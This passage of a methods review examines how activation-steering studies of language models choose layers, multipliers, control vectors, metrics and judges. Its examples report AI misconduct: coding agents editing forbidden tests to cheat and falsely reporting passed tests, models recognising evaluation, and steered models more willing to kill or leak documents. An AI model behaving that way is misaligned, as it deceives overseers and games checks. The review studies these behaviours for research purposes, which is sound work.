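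The tuning also determined the sign of the multiplier. Vectors for Scientist and Contrarian reduced sycophancy on both models, but Kelkar and colleagues had to add them on Gemma and subtract them on Qwen. This does not fit the simple explanation that steering towards a critical role makes a model less sycophantic. They dropped both roles from the main analysis, partly because of the change of sign, and also dropped two other vectors. They published the dropped results in an appendix and acknowledged that the narrowing "introduces researcher degrees of freedom". Using separate test questions does not protect against this, because they decided which vectors to feature after seeing the vectors' effects.

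In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised that it was being tested. They wanted to steer this recognition up or down. For each of five vectors, they tried 11 windows of six layers, with the push at each layer set to 4%, 8% or 12% of the typical activation length. They chose the setting that changed the rate of section signs most. As a check on the model's abilities, they considered only settings that kept accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of reasoning questions, within 5 points of the unsteered model's.

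An accuracy limit screens out badly broken settings, but the accuracy scores are noisy too. In the first sweep, on 200 questions, the best setting for making the model act as if it were in real use was a push of 8% at layers 20 to 40, which reduced the rate of section signs by 22 points. In a second sweep, on 500 questions, the reduction was only 15 points, as expected from the winner's curse. A push of 12% at the same layers had a much larger effect in the second sweep and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The first sweep had also included that setting, so it had presumably failed the accuracy limit by chance.

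Donnelly and colleagues used 12% for their main results. At 13% the effect was larger still, with section signs in 40% of answers instead of 47%, and accuracy fell by 4 points, which was within the original limit. Accuracy hardly changed at 12%, so that choice is easy to defend, but applying the original rule strictly would have meant choosing 13%.

The researchers did not report results on the prompts they used for tuning, and most of the datasets they reported were different too. On StrategyQA, the chosen setting reduced the rate of section signs from 98% to 47%, a drop of 51 points. On three other sets of test questions, the drops were 25, 21 and 9 points. The StrategyQA rate had a standard error of about 2 points, so luck cannot explain much of the difference. The setting works better on StrategyQA, which had also supplied some of the model's training examples. If the researchers had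 reported results only on new StrategyQA questions, they would have avoided the winner's curse but still given a misleading idea of how well the setting works elsewhere.

### Steering too hard

An accuracy limit helps only if it tests the ability that steering damages. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied whether coding agents cheat more when they are failing. They had language models write short stories about everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano or repairing a leak, with the work going either well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story gave them a vector for "task badness".

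The researchers chose the layer by testing how well each layer's activations could distinguish new stories that were going well from those going badly. In Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy peaked at layer 51. The test did not measure cheating, so the researchers could not use it to favour a layer that gave a large drop in cheating. But accuracy was also high at many other middle and late layers, so the case for layer 51 over its neighbours is weak. Also, the layer where a state is easiest to detect may not be the one where steering has the most effect.

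Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues then gave Qwen a coding task from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark in which contradictory tests make an honest solution impossible. The instructions forbade the agent to change the tests. Without steering, Qwen cheated in 97% of runs. The researchers subtracted the task-badness vector at four strengths, each a fraction of the activation length. Among the runs without cheating, they also counted those in which the agent pointed out the contradiction after the system rejected its solution.

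| Multiplier | Runs with cheating | Replies that point out the contradiction, in runs without cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | – |
| −0.125 | 83% | – |
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At −0.25 the agent still recognised that the tests were impossible, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. When it did cheat, it typically first edited a test at turn 62, compared with turn 45 without steering. At −0.5 the agent had largely lost the ability to recognise failure, so it had no reason to cheat. In 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a test had passed, even right after a message that the test had failed.

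A team that chose the multiplier by the cheating rate alone would pick −0.5 and report that steering had eliminated cheating. But at −0.5 the agent was misreading its test results, which the researchers discovered by reading what it wrote after each rejection. Some obvious checks would not have revealed this. The agent solved the ordinary version of the same task in 20 out of 20 runs, because on a solvable task it is right to believe that the tests have passed. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, fell by 3.7 points, within a 5-point limit like that of Donnelly and colleagues. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 5.8 points, which would narrowly fail that limit, but neither drop indicates that the agent was misreading its test results.

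Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues treat multipliers between −0.25 and 0.25 as usable, and their headline result of 39% comes from the edge of that range. They seem to have chosen the range after seeing the results, but they had good reasons for it besides the cheating rate, and they published the whole curve. The curve shows that at −0.125, a more cautious limit, the agent still cheated in 83% of runs.

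The whole curve does not show how much task badness contributes to cheating in ordinary use. The push at a multiplier of 0.25 is about ten times as large as the natural rise in task badness before the agent cheats, and the researchers accept that natural variation probably explains only part of the cheating.

The steering results for Qwen also rest on two tasks, both from the same software library. The drop from 97% comes from one task, where the cheating rate had almost no room to increase. The researchers therefore used the other task to show that adding the vector raises cheating, from 41% without steering to 75% at a multiplier of 0.125 and 87% at 0.25. They would need to test more tasks to learn whether the same multipliers work elsewhere.

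Results from other models suggest that they may not. The researchers used much smaller multipliers in Gemma-4-31B. On one ImpossibleBench task, a multiplier of −0.12 reduced cheating from 42% to 20%. On a set of business-writing tasks whose instructions did not clearly forbid copying a competitor's work, a multiplier of −0.06 barely changed the rate, from 35% to 32%.

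## Choosing the contrast and the control vectors

Researchers name a steering vector after the behaviour they intended, but its direction depends on every difference between the two sets of text they built it from. The effect they report also depends on what they compare the steered model with, such as the unsteered model, or the model steered with a random or unrelated vector. They can therefore misdescribe what a vector does even if they choose the layer and multiplier carefully.

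### The automated-grader study

*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a LessWrong post, reported that a model behaved worse when steered towards the idea that a machine would mark its work. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one added that a script would verify the answer and the other that a human would evaluate it. The researchers used the average difference between the paired prompts' activations at layer 36 of Qwen3.6-27B as their steering vector.

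The researchers tested the steering on scenarios related to Anthropic's blackmail test. Steering towards the script made the model more willing to cause an executive's death and to leak documents, though it blackmailed slightly less. In Machiavelli, a set of text adventure games, the steered model sought more power and killed more often, but deceived and manipulated less. They took the results as evidence that the model adopts a different persona when it expects automated grading.

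The contrast doesn't show whether the harm came from mentioning an automated grader or from steering away from a human one. To find out, the researchers rebuilt the vector, changing it from A − H to N − H, where A, H and N are the average activations when the prompt mentions an automated grader, a human grader and no grader, respectively.

| Test | Original vector (A − H) | Rebuilt vector (N − H) |
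|---|---|---|
| Agentic misalignment, steering towards the human | Less misconduct | Less misconduct |
| Agentic misalignment, steering away from the human | More misconduct | No increase |
| Machiavelli, steering away from the human at strength 0.3 | Sharp rise in power-seeking, killing and suffering | No such rise |

The benefit of steering towards a human grader therefore persisted on the agentic misalignment tests, while the harm appeared only when the contrast included a script. This fits the researchers' view that the script was responsible. However, N − H had a cosine of about 0.8 with N − A, the matching vector for the script. (The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.) Both vectors probably encode mostly whether the prompt mentions a grader. If they are equally long, a push along N − H moves the model only about a third as far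 in the original direction, A − H, as a push of the same length along A − H itself. The researchers acknowledged that stronger steering might have closed the gap on Machiavelli.

A reader of the post noticed another problem, which was that the contrast changed both the grader and the standard. The script would check whether the answer was correct, while the human would rate how good it was. The reader wrote four prompts, one for each combination of grader and standard, and built one vector for the change of grader and another for the change of standard. The original vector had a cosine of 0.66 with the first and 0.76 with the second. The reader then removed the overlap between the two new vectors and steered with each separately.

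| Vector | Murder, −0.1 to +0.1 | Leaking, −0.1 to +0.1 | Murder, −0.3 to +0.3 | Leaking, −0.3 to +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% to 88% | 72% to 88% | 14% to 84% | 34% to 92% |
| Script or human only | 72% to 72% | 72% to 72% | 32% to 74% | 82% to 90% |
| Correctness or quality only | 56% to 78% | 50% to 92% | 22% to 92% | 38% to 92% |
| One random vector | 66% to 72% | 78% to 62% | 54% to 36% | 94% to 48% |

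At the lower strength, changing only the grader had no effect on either behaviour, while changing only the standard affected both. At the higher strength, changing only the grader also affected murder but still made little difference to leaking, so "automated grader" is a poor name for whatever caused the leaking.

At the lower strength, the random vector and the original vector each changed the leaking rate by 16 points. At the higher strength, the random vector changed it by 46 points and the original by 58. The random vector's effect was in the opposite direction, but the sign of a random vector is arbitrary. The murder result is much more convincing, because the original vector changed the rate by 70 points and the random vector by 18. All these rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 runs per condition and a standard error of up to 7 points for each rate.

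### Other contrasts for the same concept

The prompt format can change the vector even when the examples stay the same. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) built vectors from the same datasets with different prompt types, some with added instructions or worked examples. Cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, and no prompt type was best across the datasets. A team that tries several prompt types and reports the one that worked is therefore searching over settings, as in a sweep over layers.

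*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) built four vectors for whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, each using a different cue in the prompt. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the vectors had cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other, but the fourth was unrelated to them, even though a paper could give all four the same label.

One vector can also combine several concepts. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) split a vector built from unsafe and safe answers into simpler directions. Some of these related to rejecting requests, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

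### What each comparison rules out

A control vector can rule out particular explanations of a steering vector's effect, though it cannot show everything the steering vector encodes. The comparisons below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding, except for the comparison with a prompt, which tests something somewhat different.

| Comparison | Explanation it rules out | What it leaves open |
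|---|---|---|
| No steering | The model would have behaved this way anyway | Any push might have the same effect |
| Random vectors of equal size | Any push of this size has the effect | Any meaningful direction might have it |
| Unrelated learned vectors | Any direction the model uses has the effect | A closely related concept might have it |
| A competing vector | The effect comes from what the two targets share | The two contrasts might differ in some other way |
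| A plain prompt | Steering is needed to get the behaviour | How the vector works |

Kelkar and colleagues compared their role vectors with ten random vectors at the same multiplier. They measured sycophancy as the log-probability of the answer that agrees with the user minus that of the other answer. On Gemma, the random vectors lowered this measure by 0.15 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The vectors for the three critical roles were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond that average. On Qwen, the random vectors lowered the measure by 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91, and the critical role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that average.

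These figures imply that the roles reduced the measure on Qwen by roughly 1.7 to 2.3, and that random vectors would on average have produced between a third and almost half of that reduction. A researcher who compared the roles only with the unsteered model would credit the whole reduction to the roles. Ten random vectors also give only a rough comparison. A steering vector no better than a random one would still beat all ten with probability 1/11, or 9%. Kelkar and colleagues did not test this comparison for significance.

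Random vectors are harder to beat on some models and tasks than on others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), a random vector changed the judged score by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the normal multiplier. But in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026), random vectors greatly changed how well models classified chest X-rays. For one model, the results for all three selected steering vectors fell within or near the range for 20 random ones.

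Random vectors are also a weak control because they almost never point towards anything the model uses. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√d, or 0.014 for 5,000 dimensions. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a vector built for a particular word task with both random and structured vectors. In Qwen, the task's own vector had an effect of 0.54, but three other structured vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.67 on the same task, so the effect was not specific to that vector. A comparison with only the random vector, which scored 0.18, would have suggested that it was. In Llama, the task's own vector scored 0.82 and none of the four comparison vectors scored above 0.09.

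A control can also be too similar to the vector it is meant to test. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B against 320 random vectors and 320 "sign-randomised" ones. They made the sign-randomised vectors from the same pairs of examples as the anti-sycophancy vector, but reversed the subtraction for a random selection of pairs. They scaled every vector to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, which is a fairer match than equal length.

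The real vector beat all 320 random vectors, but it failed the strict test that Luo and colleagues had preregistered because four of the sign-randomised vectors beat it. Those four all had cosines above 0.8 with the real vector, so they were partly copies of it. About a quarter of the sign-randomised vectors had cosines above 0.5 with the real vector. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing these cosines alongside the result.

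Many steering effects do pass such checks. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) examined 109 steering settings and found an average gain of 0.124 on held-out data. Random vectors, vectors from shuffled labels and vectors matched for disruption on unrelated prompts all had average gains near zero. This is good evidence that the gain doesn't come from just pushing the model in any direction. The near-zero average is less informative for shuffled labels, because some of those vectors happen to point along the real one and others against it, so their effects cancel out.

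### The competing-target test

In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) compared a vector with one built the same way for a rival target. The targets were Kantian deontology, which asks whether an act follows the right kind of rule, and act utilitarianism, which asks how much welfare the act brings about. To build the Kantian vector, they subtracted the activations under a neutral instruction from those under an instruction to reason as a Kantian. This contrast changes two things at once, because the model has to apply an ethical framework and that framework is Kant's.

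Xu and Sun score every answer for both frameworks and define the specificity of a vector as

Spec(t) = Y_t(v_t) − Y_t(v_c)

Here Y_t is the answer's score for the target framework, v_t is the vector built for that framework and v_c is the vector built for its competitor. They calculate this with each framework as the target and average the two results.

Suppose the unsteered model scores 0.50 on both frameworks. The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score to 0.70 and the utilitarian score to 0.65. The utilitarian vector raises these scores to 0.68 and 0.66. Compared with no steering, each vector seems to work well, with gains of 0.20 and 0.16 on its own target. But the specificities are only 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02 and 0.66 − 0.65 = 0.01, an average of 0.015, so the two vectors have almost the same effect.

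The gain from the Kantian vector has a generic part, which a request for any framework would produce, and a specific part, which comes from requesting Kant's. The utilitarian vector should have about the same generic part, so subtracting the utilitarian vector's score removes that part. A random vector contains no request for a framework, so subtracting its score leaves the generic part in. In the example, a random vector that left the Kantian score at 0.50 would make the Kantian vector look highly successful. If one framework's vector has a stronger generic part than the other's, one specificity will be too high and the other too low, and averaging the two removes most of the error.

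Xu and Sun tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, steering at layer 20 of 32. They built 48 vectors per model, using three methods to turn activation differences into directions, and applied them at two positive strengths. A judge model rated each answer on three criteria per framework, which gave framework scores from 0 to 1. They fixed the vectors, strengths and analysis plan before scoring answers to eight held-out moral dilemmas. They treated a specificity of 1/12 (0.083), or half a rubric point, as the smallest useful effect and tested whether the true value was below it. A positive result on this test would be stronger evidence against a useful effect than a non-significant difference, which could be due to too little data.

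All 18 combinations of model, method and strength were below 1/12. Xu and Sun then repeated the test on 24 new dilemmas with the simplest vectors (the average difference) at the higher strength. The table gives the results for all 32.

| Model | Difference between the two prompts | Specificity of the vectors | Upper bound (95%) | Identical answers from both vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 5% |
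| OLMo-3-7B | 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 33% |

Naming a framework in the prompt separated the two almost completely, so the dilemmas and the judge could reveal a difference. The identical answers can be recognised without a judge, but on the first eight dilemmas most of Qwen's identical answers also matched the unsteered answer, so neither vector had changed them.

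The main reason for doubt is that the steering was weak. The higher strength was only a sixth to a half of the natural difference between prompted and unprompted activations, and two vectors that barely change the answers will always look interchangeable. Xu and Sun therefore tried vectors at one and two times their natural size. Most pairs still had a specificity below 1/12 or gave results too imprecise to classify. At layer 20, two pairs reached 1/12, both in OLMo, with specificities of 0.12 and 0.14. Even in those pairs, both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, and the Kantian one lowered it more. At other layers, one more pair reached 1/12, at layer 26 in Llama. Its specificity was 0.09, about a tenth of the separation that prompting achieved, and the pairs at nearby layers did not reach 1/12.

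The geometry suggests why. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors had cosines of 0.85 to 0.90 with each other, so the part that distinguished them made up only 5–8% of their squared length. The rest resembled the vector for a generic request to apply some ethical framework. Steering vectors can pass the same test, since those for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, with cosines of only 0.2 to 0.5, passed it at twice their natural size with specificities of 0.22 to 0.28.

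A better contrast helps somewhat. Subtracting utilitarian activations directly from Kantian ones removes the generic request, much as A − H removes the mention of a grader. At high strengths, this direction produced 25% to 40% of the separation that prompting did, but at its natural size it did no better than a random vector.

### Does prompting beat steering?

A plain prompt is the main practical alternative to a steering vector. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, so gibberish scored zero even if it was full of the right concept. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths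 on five instructions, then scored the best one on five others.

Prompting averaged 0.894 without any tuning of its strength. The best steering method, which learned its vector by training, reached 0.543. The ordinary difference-in-means vector averaged 0.239, and vectors from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into many simpler features, averaged 0.165.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders. When features were better selected and labelled, the autoencoders scored close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. But LoRA averaged 0.615 in AxBench, well below prompting.

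Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, beat prompting with a method that steers at every layer and learns how strongly to steer at each token. It scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model, against 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on the larger one, against 1.075. Their best single-layer vectors scored lower than prompting on both models, at 0.618 and 0.903. On a separate test of formatting instructions, prompting beat every steering method on two of four models, and at least one steering method beat prompting on the other two. This comparison slightly favours steering because it sets the best of several steering methods against one prompt. Combining steering with prompting often worked better than either alone.

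So prompting still beats the simple steering vectors that most behavioural studies use, but it no longer beats every steering method. The method that outperformed it learned by imitating the effects of successful prompts, so its success does not show that a simple contrast finds the right direction.

### When a non-specific vector is good enough

A developer who only wants a less sycophantic model may not care what the vector represents. Kelkar and colleagues' role vectors achieved most of the effect of their purpose-built sycophancy vector, although the role vectors' cosine similarities with it were below 0.17. With the Skeptic or Judge vector, Qwen also answered all 16 factual checks correctly. This developer needs to know how large the effect is on new data, what else changes and whether a prompt would achieve the same result with less effort.

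A vector that works through something several behaviours share will probably affect all of them, and the side effects can be serious. Steering towards a human grader reduced murder and leaking in the LessWrong study, but increased sycophancy on three benchmarks and cheating on ImpossibleBench.

A claim about what the model represents needs stronger evidence. Xu and Sun give the example of researchers who suppress a model's awareness of being tested to see how it would behave in real use. If their vector also makes the model more compliant or less careful, they will attribute the resulting change in behaviour to the wrong cause. Beating a random vector would not rule this out, but a comparison with vectors for compliance and carelessness might.

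## Choosing the metric

Even when a steering vector beats all its controls, the size of its effect depends on how the researchers score the outputs. They can count how often the model picks each answer, measure the probability it assigns to each answer, have a judge model rate free text, or combine several ratings into one score. These metrics can rank two vectors in opposite orders, and sometimes a vector works by one metric but not by another.

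### Several scores from the same answers

Suppose a team tests two steering vectors on the same four multiple-choice questions. For each question, it records the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. Without steering, the differences are −4, −4, −0.5 and −0.5, so the model never picks the matching answer. Vector P adds 3 to each of the first two differences, and vector Q adds 1.2 to each of the last two.

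| Metric | Change with P | Change with Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average logit difference | +1.5 | +0.6 |
| Average probability of the matching answer | +12.5 points | +14.5 points |
| Share of questions on which the model picks it | 0 points | +50 points |

P looks better on the logit difference and Q on the other two metrics. P's average logit difference includes gains on questions where the model still prefers the other answer, while the share of answers changes only when a question's logit difference crosses zero. Tan and colleagues note that the probability always rises with the logit difference. This is true for a single question, but the averages can still rank P and Q differently, as the table shows. None of the three averages shows how many questions moved the wrong way, so *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports the share of such questions separately.

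In agent tests, the choice of metric can reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose 60 of 100 unsteered transcripts are harmful. The harmful ones each score 4 out of 10 for severity, and the harmless ones score 1. With steering, only 35 of 100 are harmful, but those score 9. Steering has reduced the share of harmful transcripts by 25 percentage points but raised the average severity across all transcripts from 2.8 to 3.8.

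### Percentage points and odds

Researchers also have to choose a scale for the change. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both 4 percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by about 5.2 (from 0.0101 to 0.0526), while the second multiplies them by about 1.2 (from 1 to 1.17).

Steering has a natural connection to odds. When a model chooses between two answers, the logit difference is the logarithm of the odds, so adding a fixed amount to it multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a simple rule for steering with multiplier m, on the assumption that the model represents concepts as directions:

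log-odds after steering = log-odds before + a · m

Here a is a constant. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reaches a similar result for a simplified model, in which steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor. If the rule holds, a push that raises a behaviour from 1% to 5% would raise it from 50% to 84% in another scenario. A push that raises it from 50% to 54% would raise it from 1% to only 1.2%. The rule is much less certain for an agent that writes pages of reasoning before it acts.

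Percentage points suit a reader who wants to know how much harm to expect. In 10,000 runs, either 4-point rise means 400 more incidents. Odds are better for comparing the strength of a vector's effect in scenarios with different starting rates. In the coding study by Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, steering cut cheating from 97% to 39% in Qwen and from 42% to 20% in Gemma. These are drops of 58 and 22 percentage points, but steering divided the odds of cheating by about 51 in Qwen and 2.9 in Gemma.

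However, odds are unreliable near 0% and 100%. Going from 97 to 98 cheating runs out of 100 raises the odds from 32 to 49. People also tend to read an odds ratio as "times as likely", which is roughly right only for rare events. Going from 50% to 84% multiplies the odds by 5.2 but the probability by only 1.7. If a paper gives both raw rates, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

### From multiple choice to free text

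Multiple-choice tests are easy to run and score, but most applications need steering to work on free text. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) gave an early example of results differing between the two formats in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. When they steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility and offered it two options, it authorised a change to a more formal tone. When they asked the same question without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

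Free text can also hide an effect. Pres and colleagues steered the same model towards short-sighted choices and had it complete a sentence about taking a car now or waiting for a better one. It chose the "latter" option, which was to wait. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and "immediate", "shorter" and "short" together had 0.55. With random sampling, the model would have started a short-sighted answer more than half the time.

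In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison using Panickssery and colleagues' published vectors for two Llama 2 models. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the change in the log-probability of the answer matching the behaviour relative to the other answer. For free text, they took the median of three judge models' ratings of the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 10.

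| Behaviour | Multiple choice, 7B | Multiple choice, 13B | Free text, 7B | Free text, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | +2.82 | +3.81 | +0.29 | +2.72 |
| Refusal | +2.80 | +3.76 | −0.36 | +0.10 |
| Sycophancy | −0.29 | −0.66 | +1.74 | +0.49 |

The refusal vector worked only on multiple choice, and the sycophancy vector only on free text. Hallucination rose on both, but the free-text increase was clear only in the larger model. The free-text tests used a multiplier of 2 and the multiple-choice tests a multiplier of 1, which may partly explain the sycophancy result. Weak steering can't explain why refusal failed to rise on free text, because the multiplier was larger there. But one judge recorded no change in refusal, so those prompts may have left little room for one.

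*How Far Can You Steer?* found a similar pattern in four models, using settings fixed before the free-text test. On a scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy averaged 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, and steering in either direction raised hallucination. The two studies share a model and some data, so they are not fully independent.

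A gap can arise because a vector encodes the answer format as well as the behaviour. Gao and colleagues built vectors from questions about social norms in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters and steered with the same vectors. Averaged over four models, steering favoured the original letters more than the intended meanings under all five new assignments, and under two it pushed the models away from the intended meaning. On another dataset of moral judgements, the vectors mostly followed the meaning. The format probably doesn't explain the refusal result either, because swapping A and B hardly changed the vector's effect on multiple choice.

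Methods for analysing steering may not carry over either. Hundia and colleagues found that ranking layers by d′ worked reasonably well on free text, but they had less success predicting whether steering had worked on an individual answer. To make that prediction, they ran each finished answer through the unsteered model and checked which side of the midpoint between the two training averages its activations fell on.

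On multiple choice, this check's correlation with the true result was 0.92 to 1.00 for short-sighted choices, corrigibility and hallucination, but only −0.07 to 0.30 for survival instinct and sycophancy. On free text, the correlation varied widely with the behaviour, the model and how the researchers built the vector. A developer who tested the check only on multiple choice might have trusted it to monitor a deployed model.

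Steering can fail in more ways when the output is longer. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the summaries written by 13 models and controlled their topic, sentiment and readability. In the smallest Llama model, the average sentiment of news summaries was −0.08 with a neutral prompt, 0.27 with a prompt that asked for optimism and 0.79 with steering at a multiplier of 2. In larger models, prompting and steering were about equally effective.

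Summary quality fell sharply at multipliers above 2. Models first invented facts that suited the target, such as good news that was not in the article, and then began to repeat themselves. A sentiment score would count the invented good news as a success, and a fluency score might not detect it. In one model, readability metrics also gave conflicting results once the text degraded.

### What one overall score hides

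Researchers often combine the target behaviour and the quality of the text into one score. One example is AxBench's harmonic mean of the ratings for concept (C), relevance (I) and fluency (F):

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The harmonic mean of ratings of 1, 2 and 2 is 1.5 in any order, so a reader cannot tell from the score whether the concept was weak or the answer drifted off topic. The order of averaging also affects the score. Suppose half the answers express the concept but ignore the instruction (2, 0, 2), and the other half do the reverse (0, 2, 2). Scoring each answer first, as AxBench does, gives an average of 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, and an overall score of 1.2.

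*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the concept appears. Eleven cover side effects: relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, obeying harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The last three measure how well steering carries over to other languages, how much training data it needs and how much the choice of training examples matters.

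They tested 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, running the adjustable ones at many strengths. For each strength, they expressed each of the eleven side effects as a fraction of its scale, averaged them, and plotted the average against the concept score. The curve shows how the average side effect changes as the concept score rises, so a reader does not have to rely on one chosen strength.

Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method, which had beaten prompting on AxBench, again expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt. But it had larger side effects, averaging 12% of the scale on the bigger model. No steering method on either model both expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt and had smaller average side effects. The table gives results for the smaller model, in points on the 0–2 scales. Each cell shows English first, then the average of four other languages.

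| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| All-layer method | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

The ordinary difference-in-means vector carried over perfectly to other languages when judged by the concept alone, but its damage to relevance and fluency more than doubled.

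SteerScope's average of eleven side effects can also hide changes that cancel out. A method that loses 20 points in mathematics and gains 20 points at resisting harmful requests would look harmless if nothing else changed. Weighting the side effects equally is also a choice, so Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights. In over 99.8% of uniform draws, no method beat the prompt on both the concept and side effects. When they concentrated the weights on a few metrics, this fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger. The result therefore holds under most weightings, but it comes from two small models of one family, and most targets were topics to mention rather than behaviours like sycophancy.

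### Outcome switching

A team that measures several outcomes can present whichever looks best as the main result. In clinical trials, replacing the planned main outcome in this way is called outcome switching. Trying several metrics raises the chance of a false positive, just as trying several settings does. Closely related metrics raise it less, but they make a switch easier to justify.

With the Llama 2 results, a team could claim that all three vectors work by reporting multiple-choice results for refusal, free-text results for sycophancy and either one for hallucination. If it used the same metric throughout, it could claim only two. Testing on new questions would not reveal that the team had switched metrics between behaviours.

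The usual defence is to name one primary metric before seeing any test results and to report all the others as secondary. "Sycophancy on free text" is too vague because it doesn't specify the rating scale, whether to report an average or a share, or how to combine ratings. The primary metric should also fit the claim. A claim about deployed assistants should be tested on free text, while logit differences may work better for studying small changes inside a model. If the primary metric shows no effect and a secondary one shows a large effect, the team should report both and retest the secondary effect on new data.

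Reporting several metrics strengthens a study when the metrics agree. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports the share of matching answers and the average logit difference, then checks its results on free text.

A team can also count a setting as successful only if it passes on several metrics. *How Far Can You Steer?* selected 24 settings, allowing a loss of at most 1 percentage point on any of three ability benchmarks. On new data, 23 still changed the behaviour as intended, but only 9 also passed the ability test, so the success rate is 96% without that test and 38% with it. Some settings may have failed because of noise, since the test required even the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit. A combined rule protects only the abilities it includes. Settings chosen under a 3-point limit on the same benchmarks lowered accuracy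 by an average of 10 points on GSM8K, which the rule did not include.

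## Choosing the judge model

When a study uses a judge model to score free text or agent transcripts, the result also depends on the judge. Researchers choose the model, its instructions, the rating scale, the threshold at which a score counts as showing the behaviour, and the definition of the behaviour.

Changing only the threshold at which a score counts as harmful can reverse a result. Suppose a judge rates 100 unsteered transcripts for severity and gives 40 of them a 1, 40 a 5 and 20 an 8. With steering, the counts are 60, 15 and 25. Steering then cuts the harmful share from 60% to 40% if the threshold is 4, but raises it from 20% to 25% if the threshold is 7.

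### How judge errors change a measured rate

A judge can miss the behaviour or flag a transcript that does not contain it. Its sensitivity is the share of transcripts with the behaviour that it flags, and its specificity is the share without the behaviour that it leaves unflagged. If the true rate is p, then on average

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, a true rate of 20% gives an observed rate of 0.16 + 0.08, or 24%, and a true rate of 30% gives 31%. A real rise of 10 points therefore looks like a rise of 7. When the error rates are the same in both conditions, the observed difference is always the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 0.7 here. This means that equal error rates can't produce an observed difference when the true rates are the same.

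A judge model can make steering appear to change a behaviour when it doesn't, if the judge's error rates differ between steered and unsteered transcripts. Suppose steering has no effect on the behaviour but garbles some of the text, and the judge mistakes some of the garbled text for the behaviour. If the judge's sensitivity stays at 0.8 but its specificity falls from 0.9 to 0.8, a true rate of 20% appears to rise from 24% to 32%. The false rise is largest when the behaviour is rare, because there are more transcripts without the behaviour to flag by mistake.

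If neither the judge's sensitivity nor its specificity changes by more than 10 percentage points between conditions, the change in errors can shift the observed difference by at most 10 points. An observed drop of 50 points would still mean that the behaviour had become much less common.

### Correcting for the errors

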